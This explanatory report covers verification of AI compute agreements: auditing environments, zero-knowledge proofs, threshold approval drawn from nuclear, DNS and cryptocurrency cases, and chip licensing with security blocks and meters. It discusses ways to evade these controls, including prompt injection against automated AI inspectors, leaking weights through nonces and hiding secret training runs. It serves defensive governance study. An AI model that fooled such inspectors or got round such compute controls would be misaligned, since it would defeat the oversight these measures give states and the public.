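Checking a very large training run is much harder. Cankaya suggests that an auditing environment might need only three racks of computers. If each party had one rack of 32 accelerators, that rack would have 1/3,125 of the example site's computing power. It would take 130 days to repeat one hour of the whole site's training, and almost nine hours to repeat ten seconds. Auditors would have to check tiny pieces of the run, and the operator would need to have saved the weights from just before each piece. Saving two terabytes of weights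 every ten seconds for 29 days would require about 500 petabytes of storage.

By comparison, the request rate above is about one per accelerator per second, so a single accelerator could repeat 300 typical requests in about five minutes. The design is therefore much better suited to checking how people use finished models than to checking the largest training runs.

### Three alternatives

Other proposals would replace some or all of the auditing environment. They differ mainly in where the secrets go and what the inspecting party has to trust.

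| Approach | Where the secrets go | What the inspecting party must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site auditing environment | They stay at the inspected site | Its own cluster and simple optical parts | Every site needs one |
| Mutually verified data center | To a shared building, in encrypted form | The shared building and its computers | The secrets leave their owner's control |
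| Trusted hardware in the chip | They stay in the protected part of the chip | The chip's design, maker and private key | The owner has physical access to the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | They stay with the inspected party | The mathematics and the traffic records | Proofs take a lot of computing power |

Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center that the parties build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a neutral country. The inspected site still produces commitments, using either network taps or features of its chips. It then sends encrypted records to the shared center, where computers check them against the commitments, run the tests, give both parties the results and delete the data. Nothing enters or leaves the building unless both parties agree. Each party might also keep the right to wipe every computer there if it feared an attack.

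One center could serve many sites, so there would be fewer places to guard. The center could also keep a developer from using a model before the checks were complete. The developer's chips would encrypt the finished model with one key from each party, and the inspecting party would hand over its key only after the model had passed.

The main drawback is that secrets have to leave the site, which Cankaya's standard design doesn't allow even for encrypted data. A government might accept this for a commercial model but not for a military one. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known solution. The two designs could be combined by putting the three clusters in a neutral building, but the secrets would still have to travel there.

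With trusted hardware, the chip provides evidence by using its built-in private key to sign a statement about which code it is running, while confidential computing protects the data. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of all the technical methods. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, but Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia didn't design the version in its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The inspected party has the chips in its own building and could have years to attempt such attacks.

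*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip. It would encrypt the chip's data, count its operations and erase its own secrets if someone tampered with it. Rivals would not have to trust the whole AI chip, but they would still need to agree on who makes the processor. Manufacturers would also need years to replace enough of the chips already in use.

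A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the neutron comparison of warheads, could also show that a committed model produced a particular answer. The inspecting party's computers would not handle the secrets, so the parties would not need the three clusters. They would still need taps, because a proof that one computation took place doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

The obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The pass requires about 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 can perform in about half a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long as the pass.

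Random sampling makes this more affordable. The cost of 300 proofs is

*300 × 803 seconds = 240,900 seconds*,

or about 2.8 GPU-days, meaning that one A100 would need 2.8 days and three would finish in less than a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspecting party would have the same confidence as after 300 successful re-executions. For a site with 100,000 accelerators, this is a negligible amount of work.

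Frontier models are much larger, however. In zkLLM's tests, the GPU time per proof grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would need 10 times as much GPU time, or 28 GPU-days for 300 proofs. If GPU time grew in proportion to model size instead, the same proofs would take 280 GPU-days. A large site could manage even that, though longer requests would add to the total.

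Three technical limits of zero-knowledge proofs may matter more than their cost. Existing systems generally reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret. They also calculate with whole numbers, so their results can differ slightly from those of the actual chips, and nobody has shown how to reproduce the chips' rounding efficiently inside a proof. Finally, proofs of training are less developed than proofs about finished models. *ReplayAudit* includes a checker for exact training arithmetic, but its test case has only two layers, and the checker still has to read the private values. For now, zero-knowledge proofs look more promising for checking finished models, where they could later replace the auditing environment, than for checking training.

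### Objections and replies

One objection is that software may assess content poorly. Checking whether a model is on a list requires no judgment, but judgment is needed to decide whether a conversation about viruses was a biology lesson or part of a weapons plan. Human inspectors can't read the conversation without breaching confidentiality. Cankaya therefore suggests automated inspectors, AI models that read records inside the auditing environment and return a verdict. Hausenloy and Li demonstrated an inspector built on Claude that used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to distinguish training from the use of finished models. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, an inspector may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

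Such an inspector can be fooled, for example by instructions addressed to it in a record. False alarms are also a problem. If inspectors check a million records a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they will raise about 100 false alarms daily. If only one record in a million actually breaks the rules, almost every alarm will be false.

A second inspector, built on a different model, could review the alarms. If it independently made the same mistake one time in 100, only one false alarm a day would remain, but similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The inspecting party can also recheck old records with newer inspectors, so a cheat would have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. These measures could make automated inspectors useful for choosing which records to examine more closely, but a single verdict from one of them would be weak evidence that a state had broken a treaty.

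Training is also harder to enclose than running finished models, because the accelerators constantly exchange weight updates. According to Cankaya, the parties would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on its internal links, which carry so much data that the taps could probably record only a sample. A training run spread over several cities has no single perimeter. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency.

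The updates still have to travel between the sites. If every site has taps, the inspecting party can match the traffic leaving one site with the traffic arriving at another, and require an explanation for both. Sending two terabytes every hour would add 48 terabytes a day, more than half of the customer traffic estimated for the example site. Better compression would make the updates harder to notice, and the method fails if any site is hidden.

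The most serious objection is that nobody has built the full system. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Companies already use some of the parts, such as network taps, for security and financial regulation. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic on its Frankfurt network. Researchers have also built a prototype called TrustGuard, which uses a small trusted device to check another processor's work before releasing the output. These examples show that the individual functions are feasible, but most of the existing equipment was built for owners who trust it.

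A hostile state could also build a replica of the system and secretly practice attacking it. Cankaya replies that a covert adversary would have to defeat every layer at once. This argument is reasonable for the taps, where the main danger is undeclared work and a small leak may be tolerable. It is less convincing for the auditing environment, where detecting a theft would not recover the stolen information. The parties could reduce this risk by first testing the environment with invented customer data and a model whose weights are already public, while teams from both sides try to extract information.

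## Threshold approval in nuclear command, internet security and finance

Unlike an audit, threshold authorization can stop a run before it starts. Armed forces have used shared approval since the 1950s, and internet engineers and cryptocurrency firms adopted it later. Attackers carried out the two thefts described below without breaking any cryptography. In one, a single company could reach the threshold alone, and in the other, honest key holders misread what they were signing.

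### Nuclear weapons

American nuclear forces follow a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or certain parts of one. Under the Defense Department's definition, both people must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task, so a guard who doesn't understand the technician's work can't serve as the second person.

Requiring more people to check something helps little if they don't do the checks properly. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a bomber with twelve cruise missiles, six of which still carried nuclear warheads. Several people should have caught the error before takeoff, but they skipped the checks or looked at only some of the missiles. The crew unknowingly flew the warheads to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

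Minuteman missiles, in service since 1962, add a vote between separate sites. A squadron has 50 silos and five underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two officers. To send a center's vote, both officers must turn their switches together, and one person can't operate all the controls. Votes from two centers launch the missiles, so a launch normally takes four officers. In case only one center survives in a war, a single vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another center cancels the command.

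An officer who refuses can stop their own center's vote, but not the launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, pointed out that two crews could launch even if the other three refused.

Before they vote, the officers compare a coded order with codes from a safe in the center. A match shows that the order is authentic, but not why it was given. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without any other official's agreement, so the votes protect against a rogue crew but not against a bad decision by the president.

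A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. At some bases, a lone American sentry had been guarding bombs already loaded on allied aircraft. With the locks, having the weapon was no longer enough to use it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, since a thief could otherwise try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit code. Designers of AI controls face a similar problem, because the operator has the chips in its own building and someone else has to hold the permission to use them.

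A lock's security also depends on how people manage the code. Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Either way, people who must act fast have a reason to weaken a lock that slows them down.

Britain and the United States applied threshold approval to the Thor missile by agreeing that any launch would be a joint decision. The Royal Air Force operated 60 of these American missiles in England from 1958 to 1963. A British officer held the key to launch the missile, and an American officer held the key to arm the warhead, which remained in American custody. Each officer took orders from his own government, so neither government could launch a missile without the other.

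Thor is the nuclear example closest to an approval shared by rival states. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives American and Chinese inspectors the same kind of mutual veto over training runs. But the two countries in the Thor arrangement, Britain and the United States, were allies. The missiles also stood on British bases, so a British government prepared to overpower the American officer could have taken his key.

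These arrangements all control who can use a weapon, but none verifies compliance with a treaty. A state with flawless launch controls could still own more missiles than the treaty allows.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain, with the root key signing key at the top. Anyone able to misuse this key could make forged answers look genuine.

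The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one near each coast of the United States. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to use it. They sign a set of working keys, held by the company Verisign, that then sign the root of the DNS for three months.

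Each site has seven crypto officers, who are members of the internet community and don't work for ICANN or Verisign. Each officer has the key to a deposit box at the site that contains a smart card, and the signing device needs at least three of the seven cards. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to recover the root key if both sites were lost. LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, published one officer's account of a ceremony in April 2025. Four officers took part, one more than the minimum.

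ICANN's own staff also divide the work. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) gives separate roles to the person who runs the ceremony, the people who control the safes, and internal and external witnesses.

Everyone present follows a script. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information*, and also records the ceremonies on video. Before the device signs anything, the administrator displays the hash of Verisign's request. A Verisign representative reads out the hash from Verisign's own copy as a list of words, because people compare words more reliably than long strings of digits. If the lists match, the officers know the device is about to sign what Verisign sent.

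Five of the seven officers at one site would have to stay away to block a ceremony there, and even then the other site could hold it.

ICANN could bypass the officers more easily, because it controls the buildings and the safes. In February 2020, a lock failed and a locksmith had to drill into a safe before the ceremony. Two months later, the pandemic prevented officers from traveling, so some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three. ICANN's staff could therefore physically misuse the root key, but they would have to do it on camera or break seals that the officers would inspect at the next ceremony.

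Approving AI training runs this way would be harder. Applications would vary, whereas the signing requests are much the same every quarter. Some approvers might also want to obstruct training runs, while everyone at a signing ceremony wants it to succeed. In an emergency, rival governments are unlikely to mail their keys to the inspected party.

Replacing a widely trusted key, such as the root key, can be slow. Verisign explains that the root key was first replaced only after eight years, because every server that checks the signatures has to update its copy of the public key. LACNIC cites research finding that about 90 percent of these servers had accepted the new key during the second replacement. Chips that store the approvers' public keys would need similar updates whenever an approver was replaced.

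### Ronin: five keys within one company's reach

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, built for the online game Axie Infinity. Its "bridge" held players' money and released a withdrawal when five of nine validators, the computers that check transactions, had signed it. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, so it needed only one outside signature to approve a withdrawal.

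Axie DAO, a separate organization, ran another validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions for it. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Sky Mavis could therefore still reach the threshold by itself, and so could anyone who broke into its systems.

On March 23, 2022, hackers did this after compromising an employee. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, together worth roughly $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

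The validators signed both withdrawals without anyone having to look at them first. Ronin's *Back to Building* acknowledges that Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. An AI regime can't rely on someone noticing a missing approval by chance, so it needs to compare the approvals with what the chips are doing throughout the run.

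Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to keep up with the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. The company then needed four outside signatures instead of one, but withdrawals could halt if any two validators went offline.

Sky Mavis identified the small number of validators as the root cause. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators is only part of the remedy, because a company that ran 51 of 100 validators could approve any withdrawal alone if the threshold were 51.

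### Bybit: three signers and one misleading screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept part of its funds in an offline wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that at least three people had to approve each transfer. The security firm Cyfrin puts the total number of key holders at six.

The thieves deceived the signers and didn't need to steal any keys. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe, and the thieves altered the page so that it worked normally except when Bybit used this wallet. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but their signatures gave the thieves control of this wallet.

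Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to Cyfrin, he checked the web address and the destination on his screen, but admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on the separate device that held his key. The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025) reports that his finance chief called thirty minutes later to tell him about the hack. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

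Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who said that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Carelessness explains only part of the failure. Rivas and colleagues show that the real and altered requests would have looked similar on such a device, because much of the information was not human-readable. Bybit had also approved a similar, legitimate transaction the month before. A more careful signer might have noticed the difference and reported it, but a procedure that relies on busy people comparing strings of digits will probably fail eventually.

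Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign that its own infrastructure had been compromised. If that is right, the exchange lost the money even though its keys and computers were secure. The signers were separate people with separate keys, but they all relied on the same supplier to tell them what they were signing.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet that could make only ordinary transfers could have shown each request in readable form. They also suggest a separate internal service that checks every transaction against preset rules. Unlike a tired signer, the service would apply the same rules every time, but it would need a source of information other than the altered web page.

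### Two-party approval in AI laboratories

AI developers already use a small threshold to protect model weights. In 2023 Anthropic proposed that nobody should have permanent access to a laboratory's most critical systems. Employees would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. In June 2024 OpenAI described a similar practice, in which more than one person must approve access to storage that contains model weights.

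Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the rule works in practice. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Automatic expiry would also have ended the forgotten permission at Ronin.

The rule works best against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. It is less reliable against employees themselves. Requiring a second person makes theft harder for the employees who use two-party approval. But these employees can request temporary access to systems that process the weights, so Anthropic's security standard counts them among the "sophisticated insiders" it does not aim to stop.

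Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, but it kept two-party approval. In its risk report that month, Anthropic says a second employee must approve access to model weights and "other sensitive resources". Staff with privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new policy still commits the company to at least the 2025 level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

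Anthropic (2026) also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. Such records might expose two employees who had approved each other's requests improperly. They could also help outside inspectors, but only if Anthropic let the inspectors check the records.

Two-party approval inside one company is a weak model for an agreement between rivals. Both approvers work for the same company, which could order them to approve a request, and both are subject to the same government. The rule also controls who can access the weights, not how much computation a training run may use.

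### Two tests for approvers of AI runs

The first test is whether the keys are independent. To apply it, a designer can look for the smallest group that could obtain a valid approval by giving orders, stealing keys or deceiving the signers. The table shows the result for each case, along with what the signers could check.

| Case | Approvals needed | Smallest group that could obtain approval | What the signers could check |
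|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | Votes from 2 of 5 centers | The president | Whether the order was authentic |
| Thor | Both of 2 keys | Two governments | Whether their own government's order was authentic |
| DNS root key | 3 of 7 cards | ICANN staff, at high risk of exposure | Whether the request matched Verisign's copy |
| Ronin | 5 of 9 signatures | One company | Nothing, since computers signed automatically |
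| Bybit | At least 3 signatures | One software supplier | Technical details that were hard to read |
| Anthropic's weights | 2 employees | The company's management | The requester's identity and stated reason |

Five approvers in five countries may still not be independent of one another. If three of them use signing software from the same supplier, a 3-of-5 threshold depends on that supplier. The same problem arises if three approvers work for allied governments, rent servers from one cloud company or let one contractor manage their keys. When an approver temporarily lets someone else sign, the permission should expire automatically and the other approvers should all know about it.

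The second test is whether each signer can check what they are signing. Suppose the operator of the example site asks to perform 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take the whole site 58 days. But if the compute license lasts 90 days, it permits 3.1 × 10^26 operations, over 50% more. An approver who sees only the operator's summary can't notice the discrepancy, so each approver needs a device from a different supplier that reads the license itself and displays the number of chips, the number of operations and the expiry date in plain language.

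The approvers will not be able to read the commitments to the starting weights and training data, because a hash does not show whether it belongs to a weather model or a forbidden one. At a DNSSEC ceremony, comparing hashes is enough because Verisign can confirm what it sent. An applicant for a training run may be lying about the files, so the approvers also need the auditing environment to confirm that the committed files match their description.

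Bybit's signers thought they were moving money when they were handing over control of the wallet. AI approvers could similarly mistake an update to the ruleset, which determines what every chip will allow, for a license for one run. The two should require different keys and look different on the approver's screen, and a ruleset update should take effect only after a delay. Unlike missile crews, who have minutes to act, an approver considering a run of several weeks can wait a day.

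## How chips can be made to wait for several approvals

Approvers can't lock an operator's chips in a safe, as is done with the DNS root key, so they have control only if the chips stop working when a signature is missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers James Petrie's design for this the most detailed so far. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes adding thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to every AI chip. Each block disables one essential part of the chip unless the block has recently received a valid compute license.

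### One license, step by step

1. A security block generates a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, who decides whether the chip may run.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
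6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it lets through. At zero, it lets nothing more through until a new license arrives.

The nonce stops an operator from using the same license twice, because the block will have switched to a new nonce. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a repeat is extremely unlikely even after trillions of licenses. The operator can't forge a license either, even by taking the chip apart, because the block contains only a public key, which can't be used to sign licenses.

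Each block controls a simple circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A flaw that all the blocks share would make this much easier, so Petrie would mix several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

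The nonces could also carry secrets out of the building. Each chip sends about 10 kilobytes of them per renewal, or 1 gigabyte for the whole example site. Nonces and encrypted data both look random, so sabotaged blocks with access to a model could send encrypted pieces of it in place of nonces. A two-terabyte model would take about 38 years to leak with weekly renewals and five and a half years with daily ones. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks build the nonce from an identification number and a counter, so the operator can predict those nonces and would notice any other data.

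### Why permission has to expire

Leaving the chips unlocked and sending an "off" signal if something goes wrong would be unreliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chips and could block the signal by unplugging a cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable way to turn chips off remotely is to stop renewing a license that expires. An owner who blocks all messages then also blocks the next license, which the chips need to keep running.

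However, a broken connection can stop an honest site, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days. This leaves time to repair the connection, use a satellite link or carry the licenses in on a storage device.

Power failures are harder to handle, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts. The approvers can't sign replacement licenses in advance, since they don't know the new nonces. They also have to decide how much allowance to restore. An operator might claim that the power failed on the first day of a license when it failed on the sixth, so the approvers need independent evidence of the timing, such as the arrival times of hashes from the network taps.

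### Two ways to require several approvals

Petrie recommends that several parties share control of the signing key to protect it from theft, but leaves a full scheme for approval by independent parties to future work. One way to build such a scheme is to store every approver's public key in the chip and have the chip count valid signatures.

The other way is a threshold signature, which the approvers produce together and the chip checks with a single public key. It relies on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the secret. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the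 axis anywhere. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a group with too few points learns nothing about the secret.

If approvers rebuilt the private key from their shares each time, the computer that combined the shares could briefly sign anything. FROST, a protocol that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, avoids this. Each participating approver first commits to fresh random numbers, then uses its share of the key to calculate part of the signature. A coordinator combines the parts into one ordinary-looking signature. If the approvers also created their shares jointly, the complete key never exists in one place.

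| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Every approver's public key and the number required | One public key |
| Who approved | Anyone with the license and the public keys can tell | The signature doesn't show it |
| Replacing an approver | Every chip needs a new list | The approvers issue new shares, and the chips stay the same |
| Main danger | Some chips keep the old list | Former approvers keep their old shares |

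A threshold signature makes replacement easier, especially in Petrie's main design, where nobody can change the public keys after manufacture. But the old key shares must be destroyed, because whoever holds three of the original five can still sign, even after the approvers have issued new ones. Three approvers could also rebuild the whole key and give it to one government, and the chips would accept that government's signature as if three parties had approved.

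Rivals that want to know who approved what would therefore do better with separate signatures, at least where a programmable processor can update the list. Separate signatures also work with any signature algorithm. A large quantum computer could break the type of signature FROST uses, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends quantum-resistant signatures for rule updates.

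With either method, the approvers can't examine every license. If each chip has 1,000 security blocks, the example site produces 100 million nonces per renewal. The approvers would have to review one request for the whole site and let their devices sign the batch.

### Approving chips, runs and rules

Petrie and colleagues distinguish between a license to operate a chip, approval of a particular training run, and an update to the ruleset. The table lists suggested requirements for each decision.

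| Approval | What the approver must see | What can stay committed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the chips | Number of chips, allowance, expiry date and the verdict of the latest inspection | Everything about the workload |
| A particular training run | Number of chips, operations, dates, type of workload and a verdict that the files match their description | Starting weights, training data and code |
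| A change of rules | The full text and code of the new rules, and when they take effect | Nothing in the rules themselves |

An operating license is the least intrusive option because it doesn't depend on what the chips compute. For the same reason, it can't tie an approval to one run. Petrie suggests that later versions of the blocks could permit work only on specific model weights. Until then, approvers can promise to sign for one run only, but the chips can't stop the operator from using the approval for a different run.

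A rule change needs the most openness because it affects every chip. Approvers who saw only a hash would be unable to tell what they were approving, like Bybit's signers. They could instead read the published code, build the program from it on their own computers and check that the program's hash matches the one they are about to sign.

### How a chip accepts new rules

Petrie and Aarne give an algorithm that the guarantee processor beside the AI chip would use to check updates to the ruleset. The processor calculates the hash of the proposed update and goes through the attached signatures one by one. It skips any signer who is not on the list of approvers or has already been counted, and checks the other signatures against the hash. It accepts the update as soon as it has *k* valid signatures from different approvers.

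Suppose the rule is 3-of-5 and the approvers are A, B, C, D and E. An update arrives with two signatures from A, one from D, one from an outsider and one that B made for an earlier version. The processor counts A once, counts D, ignores the outsider's signature and rejects B's because it was made for a different hash. That makes two valid approvals, so the update fails unless E also signs.

The algorithm doesn't check whether the update is newer than the installed version. An operator could therefore reinstall old rules that the approvers once signed, unless the chip also has rollback protection, which rejects any update with a version number below a stored minimum.

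Some updates should need more signatures than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a simple majority for changing a number within a set range and a larger majority for replacing the whole system. An update can also change the list of approvers or the threshold, *k*. If three signatures were enough for such a change, three approvers could remove the other two and then lower the threshold to one.

An operator might not install an update, so each compute license can specify the oldest version of the rules it will work with. The operator could then ignore a new rule only until the current license expires, which would be at most three months with a three-month license.

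Device owners may in turn want protection from the approvers. A permanent baseline ruleset could let a chip do a limited amount of work whatever the approvers decide. But if the ruleset contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Meters and throttling

A chip also needs a meter to track its usage and a way to slow down or stop when its allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several quantities the meter could measure, including arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy and data transfers.

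| Meter | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Closest to a limit on training | An operator may shift the work to circuits that the meter doesn't cover |
| Time or clock cycles | Simple and harder to manipulate | Better software does more work in the same time |
| Energy | Gives an independent check | Efficient software does more work with the same energy |

In an earlier paper that O'Gara and colleagues cite, Petrie favors clock cycles because they are easy to count and correspond reasonably well to the number of operations. A chip could use several meters, so that an operator would have to falsify the readings of all of them.

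AI chips already have performance counters, but users can reset them. A licensing meter must keep its reading when the power goes off and never run backward. Flash memory can store the reading, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the reading about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails.

When the allowance runs out, the chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance. At that speed, the example site would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for continuous control, partly because a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. A chip could also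 slow only its connections to other chips, which would hamper a large training run but let models small enough to fit on a few chips keep serving customers.

Throttling can also protect against approvers' mistakes. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), the license sets a budget, but the hardware has a fixed maximum that no license can raise.

### A seven-day license at the example site

Suppose each license gives the example site enough allowance for seven days at its usual speed. The site can then perform

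*4 × 10^19 operations per second × 604,800 seconds = 2.4 × 10^25 operations*.

A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a since-revoked American executive order required developers to report a model, needs five licenses. The first four together last 28 days and cover 9.7 × 10^25 operations. The run needs the fifth for only about 22 hours. A full fifth license would let the run continue to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the approvers should reduce it to 3.2 × 10^24.

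| Length of license | Operations it permits | Licenses for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 |

The middle column also shows how much the site could still do if the approvers changed their minds just after signing. They would have no later chance to stop the example run under a 30-day license, but 28 under daily licenses.

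These figures apply if the meter counts operations. If it counts clock cycles, the operator can run more operations on each license by making the software more efficient. At the example site, the chips reach about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. At 50 percent, a seven-day license would cover 3.0 × 10^25 operations, and the run would need four licenses instead of five.

Operators could also save up allowance. If the site left its chips idle for five weeks but collected a license every week, it could then complete the whole run without asking again. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this. A secure clock in the chip could also cancel unused allowance on a fixed date, as O'Gara and colleagues propose.

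The most important gap is that approved chips can do unapproved work. Five licenses might cover one forbidden run or five harmless ones, and the meter reading would be the same. An operator could also use most of the site for approved work and 10,000 accelerators for a secret run, which would reach 10^26 operations after 42 weekly licenses. The meter therefore can't replace the workload checks.

### Counting one run across many chips

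A guarantee processor could close part of this gap by tracking which operations contributed to which result. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which each processor keeps a list of chips and the number of operations each has performed. Whenever a chip sends data to another, it sends its list too. The receiver adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher number for chips already listed.

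The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the list, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes. At that rate, the example site would need about 3 megabytes.

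An operator could try to reset the count of operations by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as new data. To stop this, the processors could require an auditor to confirm where large files came from, or make the operator wait before using them. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a secret run of 10^27 operations would need ten segments, and the nine waits between them would add more than two years.

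Some divided projects would still avoid the limit. Petrie and colleagues note that a developer could train several models separately and combine them into one system, with each model handling different questions. Since the models exchange almost no data, the processors would count them as separate runs. The separate models would probably be less capable than one large model, so a lower limit on each run would partly compensate for this loophole.

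### Firmware, enclosures and new chips

Licensing could start with an update to the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It could also use equipment added to existing servers, or future chips designed for the purpose.

| Option | Speed of deployment | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Fastest, because it uses chips already in place | Weakest, because it relies on protection that the chips already have |
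| Added processor and enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly | Better, but an attacker may separate the added parts from the chip |
| New chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years before they replace older ones in frontier AI | Potentially the strongest, especially with many security blocks |

The estimates are from Petrie and Aarne. The chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a firmware update needs the manufacturer's cooperation. An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat that check by changing the voltage at exactly the right moment.

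An enclosure makes such attacks harder. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one immediately erases its keys or permanently disables the chip. But the enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and any opening for air or coolant is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, although nobody outside government knows what this would cost per chip.

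That cost matters because a large run needs thousands of chips. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend at most $100,000 per chip. A government could spend more and might also have influenced the chip's design or manufacture. Inspectors would therefore need to take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design.

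A system that relies on new chips would be slow to take effect, because manufacturers need an estimated one to four years to change their designs and older chips remain useful for frontier AI for about three or four years after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during the transition. A state with a large stock of older chips could keep using them without a license.

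### How the proposal has changed

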